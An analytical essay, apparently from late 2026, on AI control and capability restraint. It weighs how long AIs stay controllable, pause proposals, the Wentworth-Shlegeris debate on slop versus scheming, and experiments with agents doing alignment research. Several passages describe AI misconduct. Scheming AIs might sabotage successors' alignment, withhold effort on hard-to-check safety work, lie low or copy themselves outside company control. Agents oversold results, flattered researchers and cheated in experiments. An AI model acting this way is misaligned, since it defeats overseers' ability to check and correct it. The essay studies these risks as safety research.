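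A company would need about three and a half times as much labour to double its rate of progress through labour alone. If computing power grew at the same rate as labour, doubling both would be enough, and computing power would account for almost half of the speedup. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the actual acceleration below 50%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain its result, but training compute is separate from the computing power companies use for experiments.

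If AI labour is the main cause of AI progress, each new model shortens the wait for the next, and a company would pass through the last part of the window fastest. If computing power matters about as much, development can speed up only as fast as the company can obtain more machines. A government could then slow development by limiting the computing power used for research, the policy Tadepalli thinks his analysis favours.

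The largest unknown is how far the acceleration will compound. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. By her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its safety policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones.

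Redwood's figure of six months or a year was already for a period in which AIs would speed up research enormously, so halving it because development has doubled in speed would count the same effect twice. METR's finding is better read as early evidence that the kind of acceleration Redwood had in mind has begun. The finding also makes it look less likely than it did in 2024 that a developer could take several years to cross the window without trying to slow down.

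### How far behind are the rivals?

The lag is easiest to measure for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculates from general benchmark scores that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives a lag of about four months for Chinese AI on a broad index of capability. Its forecasters suspected the real gap was larger, because they doubted that any Chinese model yet matched Claude Mythos Preview.

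These lags are much shorter than Redwood's one to three years, but they measure something different. A benchmark lag is the time between two models reaching the same score. The lead Redwood estimates ends only when somebody outside the leading group creates a large risk, which may also require the computing power to run many copies of a dangerous AI. A small company that downloads a model cannot run it on the scale of a leading developer. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so comparing public models understates their lead.

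In other ways the open-weight figures are too reassuring. They leave out a leading company's closest rivals, which are other companies with closed models. Any of these rivals could create a large risk by neglecting control, even before open models catch up. Theft could also remove most of a lead overnight. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model's weights.

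As development accelerates, the same lag in time also becomes a larger gap in capability. If the leader's AI improves twice as fast, a rival three months behind is twice as far behind in capability. The leader might then have a safe AI that is much better than anything its rival has, which would help it protect others. But if the leader stopped, its rival would still catch up in about three months.

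A critic of relying on control argues that a short lead could undermine even a trustworthy company. If the company believes a careless rival is one to three months behind, it may invest too little in control, feel it has no time to learn to use its AI well, and hurry on to a more capable one. A defender of control replied that development would probably be slow enough for the period to last closer to two years than two months. The lags in late 2026 are closer to the one to three months the critic feared. Outsiders could still take one to three years to pose a large risk, but that delay would have to come more from their lack of computing power than from a lack of capable models.

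### Slowing down instead

Control lengthens the window by making more capable AIs manageable. Capability restraint lengthens it by delaying their arrival. In his account of the "sweet spot", where AIs can radically improve safety work but cannot yet disempower humanity, Carlsmith describes a strategy that uses both:

1. Reach the sweet spot, or create it with better safeguards.
2. Stay there for as long as possible.
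3. Find ways to get the AIs to do the useful safety work of which they are capable.
4. Have them do a great deal of it.
5. Hope that the situation is then much better.

It may take a large investment in safeguards to reach the sweet spot and a lot of restraint to stay there. The fifth step shows that success at each earlier step would not guarantee that the danger had gone.

The argument for saving restraint until this point is that the same delay yields far more AI help than it would earlier. Pausing too late would be even worse than pausing too early, because people would be working with AIs that already had the option of taking over. But waiting at the sweet spot is also dangerous. The AIs there may lack the option of taking over only because the safeguards are working, and a company that changed its mind could use those AIs to develop more capable ones very quickly. People may also fail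 to notice when they have reached the sweet spot. Together with Carlsmith's worries about trusting anyone to brake at the last moment, these risks make some practice at slowing down beforehand look sensible.

In a later essay, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, describes two ways a developer can slow down alone. It can "burn a lead", which means using the time before its rivals catch up, or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. A developer can burn a lead without anyone's permission, but only for as long as the lead lasts. One that drops out can put more of its resources into safety research for everyone, but the companies still racing remain as dangerous as before.

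Longer delays require several developers or countries to slow down together. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pause agreed between the two countries but not enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years. The paper proposes a worldwide halt that could last for decades. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would be disastrous.

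Under this proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and monitors training runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Inspectors would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips, worth around $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

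MIRI's plan would halt development before AIs can automate AI research, whereas Carlsmith would halt it later and wants to use such AIs for safety. By late 2026, AIs were doing a growing share of the leading companies' research, so MIRI's halt would already be somewhat late. The plan would also let people keep using existing AIs, some of which may now need control measures.

The ban on research matters because better algorithms weaken any limit on computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A hidden project with a fraction *f* of the leader's computing power would then match a paused leader after

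$$t = 8 \times \log_2\frac{1}{f} \text{ months}$$

With a tenth of the leader's computing power, the project would need a little over two years; with a hundredth, about four and a half. Both times would halve if AI help made algorithms improve twice as fast, but they would lengthen if the pause left researchers with fewer computers for experiments. Carlsmith concludes that limits on computing power could probably hold for at least a few years, but that much longer pauses would require intrusive checks on research, which he finds frightening in themselves.

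Restarting development would also be difficult. An American company that wanted permission to build a more capable AI would have to show an international body why the AI would be safe, and the evidence might include the company's most valuable secrets. If some of the inspectors worked for China, the United States would expect those secrets to leak. Any covert project could then use them to catch up faster. A simple ban avoids this problem but doesn't settle how anyone would decide when to end it.

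Carlsmith thinks rivals may have less reason to race than people often suppose. He imagines that the chance of extinction is 50% if one country rushes to superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, the country has good reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which could easily outweigh the benefits of winning, in which case each country prefers to go slowly as long as the other does. This argument fails if either country doesn't believe in the danger, as Carlsmith acknowledges, and governments' beliefs may be harder to change than their incentives.

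A pause also has to reduce the danger quickly enough to justify the delay. Carlsmith assumes a death rate of 0.75% a year and a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, and that safe superintelligence would remove both. Another year of delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misalignment by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on which of these losses one counts. He expects the first few years to meet this standard easily, but is less sure about later decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only the interests of people now alive, generally favours a pause of a few years at most.

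### From open letter to proposed law

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. These tools would let governments slow it down if they later decided to, so the signatories did not have to agree on a date or length for any pause.

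*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry in September to improve its models more slowly. At the time, METR was collecting the data that would show Anthropic speeding up. This is awkward, but it is what one would expect in a race, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to do so alone.

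Amodei made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants a law that requires risk assessments and outside testing, places evaluators inside the companies, and lets the government block risky training. The law would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

A 90-day wait is about as long as the three months Redwood allowed for setting up safeguards. A company could use it to test the new model and adapt its controls, but would have little time left for the research those controls are meant to make possible. The wait would recur with each much stronger model, so if a company developed three of them inside the window, the waits would total six to nine months. The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models could keep working on the next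 system during the waits.

The proposals differ greatly in how much time they could add and in what would bring that time to an end:

| Who slows down | Possible delay | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| One leading company | as long as its lead, probably months | a rival catches up |
| Developers under Amodei's proposed law | up to 60–90 days for each much stronger model | the waiting period expires |
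| The United States alone | about six months | a Chinese company catches up |
| The United States and China, without global enforcement | perhaps a couple of years | a developer elsewhere catches up |
| Most countries, through limits on computing power | at least a few years | algorithms improve on hidden computers |
| Most countries, with limits on research as well | potentially decades | the agreement fails, or members decide it is safe to go on |

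Even the modest proposals compare well with what control research could plausibly add while AI development continues at full speed. If the window lasts a year without further research, a six-month delay is equivalent to making the range of controllable capability 50% wider, which few control researchers would promise. But control research is easier to start, because a small team can begin immediately, without the agreement that a law or treaty needs and may never get.

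### When control and restraint need each other

Better control can sometimes substitute for slower AI development, and vice versa. Suppose a company needs 30 years of safety research, its window lasts a year, setup takes the first three months, and AIs then speed up the research thirtyfold. The company would complete 22.5 years of research and need three more months to finish. It could gain those months by widening by a quarter the range of AIs it can control, by developing AI a fifth more slowly, or by having its safeguards ready before the window opens. Any one of these would be enough, so the company might as well choose the easiest.

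If the window lasts only six months, the same company finishes seven and a half years of research. It would have to make the range two and a half times as wide, or cut the speed of development by 60%. The returns to control research probably diminish too quickly for any realistic research programme to close that gap by itself, so control depends more on slowing development when AI advances faster.

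Slowing down inside the window in turn depends on control, because the company keeps running dangerous AIs throughout the delay. Suppose a scheming AI has a 1% chance each month of defeating the safeguards. Over two years, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 21%. If better safeguards cut the monthly chance to 0.1%, the two-year chance falls to about 2%. A company that plans to stay in the window for a long time therefore needs stronger safeguards than one that moves through it quickly, even if its AI is no more capable. It could switch the AIs off instead, but it would then lose the help that made the sweet spot a good place to wait.

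A halt before AIs become dangerous needs much less control, and a developer with a long lead over its rivals can use control without an agreement to slow down. In late 2026, however, the best models may already have entered the window and several companies are close together, so neither situation closely matches the current one.

Control research can also help with restraint by giving people a clearer idea of when to stop. Redwood argues that because developers can test whether they have control, the point at which they lose it should be a somewhat clearer line than some other safety standards. A government could write such a test into law, or two companies could each agree to stop if they failed it. The line would still be blurred, because the tests can miss attacks and a company under pressure might dispute every result. But an agreement to stop when an outside team defeats the safeguards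 is easier to check than one to stop when AI becomes too dangerous.

Political support can be used for either approach. Redwood thought converting it into delay would be only somewhat harder than converting it into money or computing power. The order in which developers use the two approaches also matters. A three-month pause that begins before a company has installed its safeguards might only give it enough time to install them. If the safeguards were already in place, the same pause would give a company with a thirtyfold speed-up another seven and a half years' worth of research.

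## How much of the total risk falls inside the window?

A longer window gives people more time with AIs they can still control, but it doesn't by itself make later AIs safer. If most of the danger comes from those later AIs, even perfect control of the earlier ones would leave most of it in place. John Wentworth argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (early 2025) that most of the danger does come from later AIs, and that control research therefore does little to reduce existential risk.

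### How AIs that never scheme could still cause a disaster

In Wentworth's model, developers first build transformatively useful AIs of roughly human ability and later build superintelligence. He expects superintelligence to kill people, or at least permanently disempower them, unless someone first solves technical alignment problems that look hard and that nobody yet knows how to solve. As he understands it, the hope behind control is that the early AIs will solve these problems. He accepts that the early AIs might scheme, and thinks 2–20% is a sensible range for the chance that they do so successfully. But he thinks researchers who give such a figure as the total risk from AI have left out most of the risk.

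In his account, the most typical disaster involves no scheming. A company's alignment researchers ask their new AI how to align a superintelligence, and it produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The researchers cannot test the answer by building a superintelligence, because a failed test could kill them, and all their experience is with much weaker AIs. They conclude that they have solved the problem, the company lets its AIs improve themselves, and if anybody notices the mistake, it is by then too late.

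Wentworth illustrates the difficulty with an image search for "baby peacock", which returned AI-generated pictures of tiny birds with fanned-out tails. Real chicks look nothing like this, but someone who had never seen one would have no easy way to tell. They would have to look at a real chick, and nobody will have a real superintelligence to examine before they need to have aligned it.

Several variations on the story end the same way. The company's leaders may never ask for alignment research, or may want it only for show. A large organisation may implement a good solution in a simplified form that doesn't work. The AI may flatter the researchers with clever arguments for their favourite ideas. If they ask it to criticise its own proposal, it may reassure them with an argument that has a fatal gap, because convincing a particular group of researchers is easier than solving the problem.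 In one version, the researchers check the AI for scheming, find none, and trust research that is wrong anyway.

Wentworth expects AI to produce slop about alignment while making real discoveries in physics or biology. Training rewards correct work when people can check the answer, but when they can't, it partly rewards whatever appeals to the graders. An AI can therefore learn to play to the graders' biases without any plan to harm them.

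Control research might still help if its lessons carried over to superintelligence, but Wentworth doubts that they would still apply after even fairly minor changes in how AI works. He imagines an AI whose written reasoning has grown from a short train of thought into something like the records of a whole society. Nobody could read more than a small part of it, and spot checks would miss the context. Some of the text would probably discuss deception even if the AI as a whole was well aligned. That would mean little, because a large organisation's effects can differ from what its members talk about. A charity, for example, can talk constantly about reducing poverty and achieve something quite different.

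Adding more generations of AI to the model does not change his conclusion. The last generation before superintelligence has to align the superintelligence, the generation before that has to make sure the last one does so, and so on back to people. If there were five steps and each had a 90% chance of going right, all five would go right only 59% of the time. But shorter steps should be easier, because each generation has to align only a slightly more capable one. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to whether they would all go right.

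### An argument left unfinished

Shlegeris called the essay a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but found it a very unconvincing argument for giving control less than about 20% of all safety research effort. Stopping early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research seemed robustly good to him, and he felt that anyone who would ignore the problem bore some of the burden of proof. He admitted that he had never justified a figure for the problem's importance in detail. To do so, he would have to forecast how AI development unfolds, including whether escaped AIs might push developers into building an uncontrollable superintelligence they would otherwise have avoided.

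He also thought Wentworth had defined control too narrowly. Control includes getting useful research out of AIs that are scheming, although Redwood had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that problem is simpler. He expected control to reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" AIs too, though he conceded that the phrase was vague. But he did not count the main problem in Wentworth's story, getting good research from an AI that *isn't* scheming, as a control problem.

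The practical disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. On the staffing estimates given earlier, only 5–7% of technical safety researchers work on control, far below Shlegeris's 20%, so someone could accept much of Wentworth's argument and still want control research to grow.

Eight months later, Wentworth explained why he had not answered. As he saw it, Shlegeris had accepted the limitations and replied only that scheming seemed intuitively important. Wentworth expects scheming by early AIs to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth called this disagreement a crux, and they had not argued it out.

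In another exchange, Shlegeris said Wentworth's position implied that it doesn't matter if huge numbers of AIs as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann are scheming against people, which seemed crazy to him. Wentworth answered that several other possibilities, taken together, were far more likely. The AIs that decide the outcome might arrive before there are huge numbers of such geniuses. Reading the AIs' written reasoning might still be enough to catch them. The AIs might not scheme by default, or might fail because they don't fully cooperate with one another. Or the future might be so much stranger than this picture that intuitions about it are useless.

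Shlegeris suggested that slop would be much harder to deal with if the AIs were also scheming. Wentworth replied that they probably would not scheme enough, or well enough, for scheming to be the main issue. He argued that if both problems stayed at roughly their present level, slop would be by far the bigger barrier to using AIs to align a superintelligence.

A reader objected to the comparison because some of Wentworth's variations are failures of leadership, which technical research cannot fix, and because poor judgement among researchers would ruin every kind of safety work, including alignment. Wentworth replied that both problems are smaller in a well-understood field. In electrical engineering, managers can use what is known, regulators can base rules on it, and average researchers are less likely to fool themselves. This is true of mature sciences, but alignment may not have time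 to become one. Risk outside the window is a reason to prefer other research only if that research can reduce it.

### Where control researchers expect the danger

Shlegeris does not think that the earliest useful AIs pose most of the risk either. In a talk in October 2024, he estimated how likely AIs at three levels of capability are to be scheming:

| What the AI can do | Chance that it is scheming | Shlegeris's view of the risk |
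|---|---|---|
| Speed up AI research and development tenfold | 20% | not that scary |
| Replace top human experts at essentially every task | 35% | serious, and the main target of control |
| Whatever a further millionfold increase in effective computing power brings | 55% | serious, but control does not help |

Shlegeris put most of the risk at the second and third levels, and said that the work he was presenting "basically doesn't help at all" with the third. He and Wentworth therefore agree that control does not reduce a large later risk, but they disagree about how much risk comes before it.

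Suppose a scheming AI at the second level would beat ordinary precautions half the time. The risk of a catastrophe would then be 17.5%, near the top of the range that Wentworth accepts for early AIs. Shlegeris guessed that a company could cut this risk tenfold if it put in about as much effort as companies do to be fairly secure, which would leave a risk of less than 2%.

*ControlConf 2026* reports that discussion at the control field's 2026 conference centred on two scenarios in which control most clearly helps. In the early one, before superintelligence exists, an AI that programs better than any person hacks the data centre or sabotages the alignment of its successor. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project made essentially this case, arguing that early models cannot take over the world directly but that the data centres running them offer enormous leverage. In the late one, a superintelligence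 turns out to be seeking power, and people have to try to contain it. Nearly all the keynote speakers agreed that most of the risk is still to come.

The case for control research is stronger under the early story, because safeguards are much more likely to work against a superhuman programmer than against a superintelligence. The early story also makes Wentworth's two stages harder to separate. If an AI corrupts its successor, the disaster may not happen until the second stage, even though the best opportunity to prevent it came in the first.

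Greenblatt has come to share much of Wentworth's worry about slop. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, he describes AIs that oversell their work and play down its problems, especially on tasks that are hard to check. If this continues, he expects "Slopolis", a future in which even highly capable AIs produce poor work that looks good, perhaps without recognizing that it is poor. At the start of 2025, he thought AIs were more likely to cheat in ways that were easy to spot afterwards but hard to eliminate. He says he is more optimistic than Wentworth that some company employees will notice the problem and that people can mitigate it.

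Greenblatt still worries about scheming. He expects Slopolis at about the time AIs take over all AI research and development, if people can still read most of the AIs' reasoning. But he thinks AIs will likely have gained ways of thinking or remembering that people can't read by then, in which case he would be much more worried about scheming. He would be very worried about scheming in far more capable AIs either way.

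In the online discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt and a researcher at an AI company agreed that today's AIs are very unlikely to be scheming. Wentworth would predict this, but it is weak evidence for his view, because someone who expects scheming to appear later would not have expected to see it yet either. Greenblatt recalls that in 2024 he would have given an AI as capable as Claude Mythos Preview only about a 2% chance of scheming.

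Greenblatt guesses that perhaps a third of the risk comes from scheming AIs that are not yet good enough to make human experts obsolete, and two thirds from what happens later. He would still have the safety community put about one and a half times as much effort into the earlier risk as into making the handover of safety research to AIs go well. He thinks it is harder to find work on the handover that improves safety more than it speeds up AI in general. Another researcher replied that there is plenty to try on the handover too, though the work blends into ordinary research on making AIs more capable.

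### What removing the early risk is worth

The two-stage model turns into a short calculation. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is the chance of catastrophe in the early stage and *p*<sub>2</sub> the chance of one later, given that people get through the early stage, then

$$\text{chance of survival} = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

One of Wentworth's readers considered an example with a 10% risk from early scheming AIs and a 99% risk from later superintelligence, which makes the chance of survival 0.9%. Perfect control of the early AIs would raise it to 1%. Cutting the later risk to 90% would raise it to 9%, even if the early risk stayed the same. On these figures, modestly reducing the risk from superintelligence does far more good than eliminating the risk from early schemers.

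The result depends heavily on the later risk:

| Later risk | Survival with a 10% early risk | Survival with no early risk | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 1% | 0.1 |
| 90% | 9% | 10% | 1 |
| 55% | 40.5% | 45% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 72% | 80% | 8 |

The 55% row uses Shlegeris's estimate for the most capable AIs and assumes that a scheming superintelligence always wins and that nothing else goes wrong. In every row, removing the early risk raises the chance of survival by a ninth of its value, so the gain is tiny when that chance is already tiny. Control is therefore worth more the better the later stage goes. Somebody who is nearly certain that superintelligence will be fatal has little reason to care whether the AIs before it scheme. Progress in aligning superintelligence makes surviving the earlier stage more important.

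The reader who supplied the first set of numbers disagreed with Wentworth about what to do. The reader supposed that a billion dollars spent on control would halve the early risk to 5%, while a billion spent on alignment would cut the later risk from 99% to 98%. The control spending would raise the chance of survival from 0.9% to 0.95%, and the alignment spending would raise it to 1.8%. The reader thought both were well worth the money, which is a fair answer to anyone who thinks control research is worthless. But alignment raises the chance of survival by 18 times as much in this example, so a funder with only one billion dollars should still follow Wentworth and spend it on alignment.

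These figures assume that a billion dollars roughly halves the odds of disaster in whichever stage it goes to. If the later risk is 20%, the same assumption gives a much closer result. Spending the money on control raises survival from 72% to 76%, and spending it on alignment raises survival to 80%, so the gain from alignment is only twice as large. If control were also somewhat cheaper to improve, perhaps because fewer people have worked on it, the two could easily be equally good uses of money.

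The 20% row is a hypothetical case, not a forecast. Greenblatt's view, published by Redwood Research, is that getting the risk of takeover by wildly superhuman AI below even 30% would take large advances in alignment. The favourable rows are cases where somebody has already made those advances, possibly with the help of controlled AIs.

### When early sabotage raises the later risk

The formula treats the later risk as fixed once people have survived the early stage. This is hard to believe even on Wentworth's account, in which the later risk depends on how good the early AIs' research was, because a scheming AI could sabotage that research.

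A commenter on *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* pointed out that even AIs too weak to take over could do damage that carries over into later AIs. A reader of Wentworth's essay described another route, in which unsupervised copies of an AI might do their own research and produce a far more capable AI without the company knowing.

Suppose that early AIs have a 10% chance of taking over directly and a further 20% chance of secretly sabotaging alignment research, and that the sabotage raises the later risk from 20% to 60%. The chance of survival without control is then

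$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 64\%$$

Perfect control of the early AIs raises this by 16 percentage points, to 80%. The gain was half as large when the sabotage was left out.

Sabotage matters much less if the later risk is already 99%. Even if sabotage made disaster certain, perfect control would raise survival only from 0.7% to 1%. An AI can do great harm by spoiling research that would otherwise have worked, but little by spoiling research that was slop anyway. The carry-over argument is therefore strong for people who expect honest AIs to really help with alignment, but it gives Wentworth little reason to change his mind.

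One of Wentworth's readers assumed that a scheming AI would hold back more in safety research than in work on making AI more capable. Another pointed out that the AI would have an alignment problem of its own, since a superintelligence might wipe it out as readily as it would wipe out humanity. The AI might therefore sabotage capability work instead, to delay its successor. But capability work has clearer measures of success, which make poor performance easier to notice, so safety research may be the easier target even for an AI that has no special reason to prefer it.

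People's chance of catching a scheming AI also depends on what it expects of its successors. Greenblatt thinks that schemers are more likely to lie low if they believe that later AIs will share their goals. Otherwise, they may panic and, for example, try to set up copies of themselves outside the company's control. Control measures have a good chance of exposing AIs that panic, but patient ones are harder to detect and have more reason to shape their successors quietly.

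Some of the carry-over may come from AIs that neither scheme nor make innocent mistakes. At the 2026 conference, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research discussed "fitness seekers", AIs that care mostly about scoring well on the task in front of them. They may do sloppy work wherever nobody can check it, and their motives may drift during use, but many would take little to satisfy. Classic control evaluations are designed for a schemer whose copies all cooperate to gain power, so a company could pass one and still get bad alignment research from a fitness seeker. If researchers can extend control to cover such AIs, it will reduce some of the risk that Wentworth attributes to slop. Otherwise, control will mostly reduce only the risk from scheming.

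## What could the added time be used for?

Extra time with controllable AIs makes nobody safer unless people use it well. In *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* (2024), a dialogue between Ryan Greenblatt and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, Habryka pointed out that control by itself isn't a success story. People get useful work and grow richer until the AIs outgrow the safeguards. Greenblatt answered with a list of uses whose benefits might last:

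- Make the first transformatively useful AIs so trustworthy that people could safely give them full power.
- Develop control or alignment methods that work on much more capable AIs.
- Use the advantage these AIs give, in partnership with governments, to stop anyone from building more powerful ones for a long time.
- Find a route that depends less on AI, such as emulating human brains on computers or raising human intelligence biologically. Greenblatt thought this would be very hard to speed up.

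Habryka doubted that controlled AIs would achieve anything so decisive. He knew of no concrete plan for using slightly superhuman AIs to make real progress on alignment, and he distrusted building them first and deciding what to do with them later. Greenblatt agreed that developers should have a plan in advance. In October 2024 Habryka wrote that anyone arguing for control had to show how the AIs could bring about a global moratorium or unprecedented progress on the hardest parts of alignment. Most people he saw start to think about control came up with commercial uses for AI instead.

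He also expected a scheming AI to withhold its best work, and to understand its training well enough to resist attempts to train it out of doing so. Greenblatt put the chance that training would basically work at about 70% if the developer had perhaps 10,000 training examples, even for a schemer that does long tasks and reasons in a form people can't read. But he noted that such training produces work that looks good to the developer and may not actually be good.

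### Greenblatt's exit plan

In the discussion of Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Greenblatt described the way out of this period that he finds promising. Developers would use controlled AIs to help build trustworthy AIs that can replace every human working on safety but are not superintelligent. The new AIs would have to be competent at hard, open-ended tasks, have good judgement, and pursue people's interests in that work without conspiring against them. Once developers had good reason to believe the AIs met these requirements, they could hand safety research over to them. The AIs would then have to work out how to align their more capable successors.

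Under the plan, people themselves would have to align only an AI somewhat better than the best human experts, not a superintelligence. Greenblatt thinks existing lines of research could make success substantially more likely. Another researcher replied that each of those lines still has a good deal left to solve. The ones that might justify ending monitoring seemed to have the most open questions.

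The handover of safety research to AIs has to come at about the right time. In 2024 Greenblatt distinguished three levels of AI: those that work like decent software engineers and speed up research tenfold, those that outdo top human scientists at nearly everything, and those slightly smarter than any human. He expected control to be breaking down by the third level. An AI good enough to replace human safety researchers is therefore only a little less capable than one that would escape control, so extra time matters most near the end of the controllable period.

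Carlsmith describes an easier goal, an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). This is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts, though people may still supervise it. They could check the research as it appears and step in only when something looks wrong. A company could then get most of the AI's speed without trusting it completely. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to take over could also do research at this level. The late-2026 evidence that AIs' hacking skill is ahead of their research skill makes this less certain.

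Companies may also hand over their research by default, without good reason to trust the AIs. Pistillo and colleagues call the gradual delegation of all AI research and development to AI agents, until no person directs, reviews or authorises the work, "Handoff". By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. People still set the overall direction and made the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. But the companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028. Greenblatt's plan requires developers to establish that the AIs are trustworthy before taking the last steps, even if that means postponing them.

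### Can AIs do research?

AI agents are getting better at the parts of research that people can hand over as separate tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its own coding agents perform, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
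|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Their success rate also varied by the kind of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. All these figures are OpenAI's estimates for tasks that somebody had already defined. A safety researcher also has to decide which question to ask, often without knowing for months whether it was a good one.

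Agents did much worse when they had to produce the idea themselves. Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) that the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' write-ups also overstated their results, which would be a serious fault in research meant to establish that an AI is safe. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

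In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then had the papers' original authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a newsletter article, argues that most other tests miss this weakness because they use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. Two papers are a very small sample, and models have improved since July. Still, agents in both tests were better at carrying out research than at coming up with good ideas of their own.

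### Results on alignment research

Two 2026 experiments put agents to work on alignment itself. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, a stand-in for people supervising AIs smarter than themselves. Their score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{trained model}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{same model trained on correct answers}-\text{weak teacher}}$$

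A score of 0 means that the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes do not reduce the strong model's performance. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

That result is impressive, but the problem was small, and the strong model had only four billion parameters, tiny by current standards. The agents' two best-studied ideas both carried over to mathematics, but only one carried over to programming. When the team tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also found several ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted.

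*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) widened the test to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round a model's rules. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours, training small models for about half an hour at a time. Each method's score was a geometric mean over several benchmarks, chosen to prevent narrow fixes, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the improvement held on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models.

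For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had proposed one, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not help.

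The most relevant result for handover comes from a trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. So a weaker AI can substantially improve the measured behaviour of a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

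A scheming AI could also do well on such an audit, which is the main limitation of both experiments. They show that agents can work quickly on alignment failures for which people have a good test, but people have no such test for scheming in the strict sense. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

### From good results to a justified handover

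Even if every experiment is sound, somebody has to decide whether the results justify trusting the next AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) examines a plan much like Greenblatt's. Developers confirm that their first research agents are not scheming, use them to build the safety case for the next generation, and hand over more of the work each time. At each step, developers need an estimate of the probability that the next generation will scheme. That estimate could look convincing but be badly wrong, even if no AI has sabotaged it.

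This goes beyond the worry about slop, because people can make mistakes when combining good evidence. Suppose that five studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming AI. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five do so is about 0.03%. But if there is also a 5% chance that they share a mistaken assumption that makes all of them clear it, the chance is just over 5%, more than 150 times as high. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-run research to have more of these shared errors than human research, because copies of an AI have the same weights and training. The volume of work would also make the connections between studies harder to trace.

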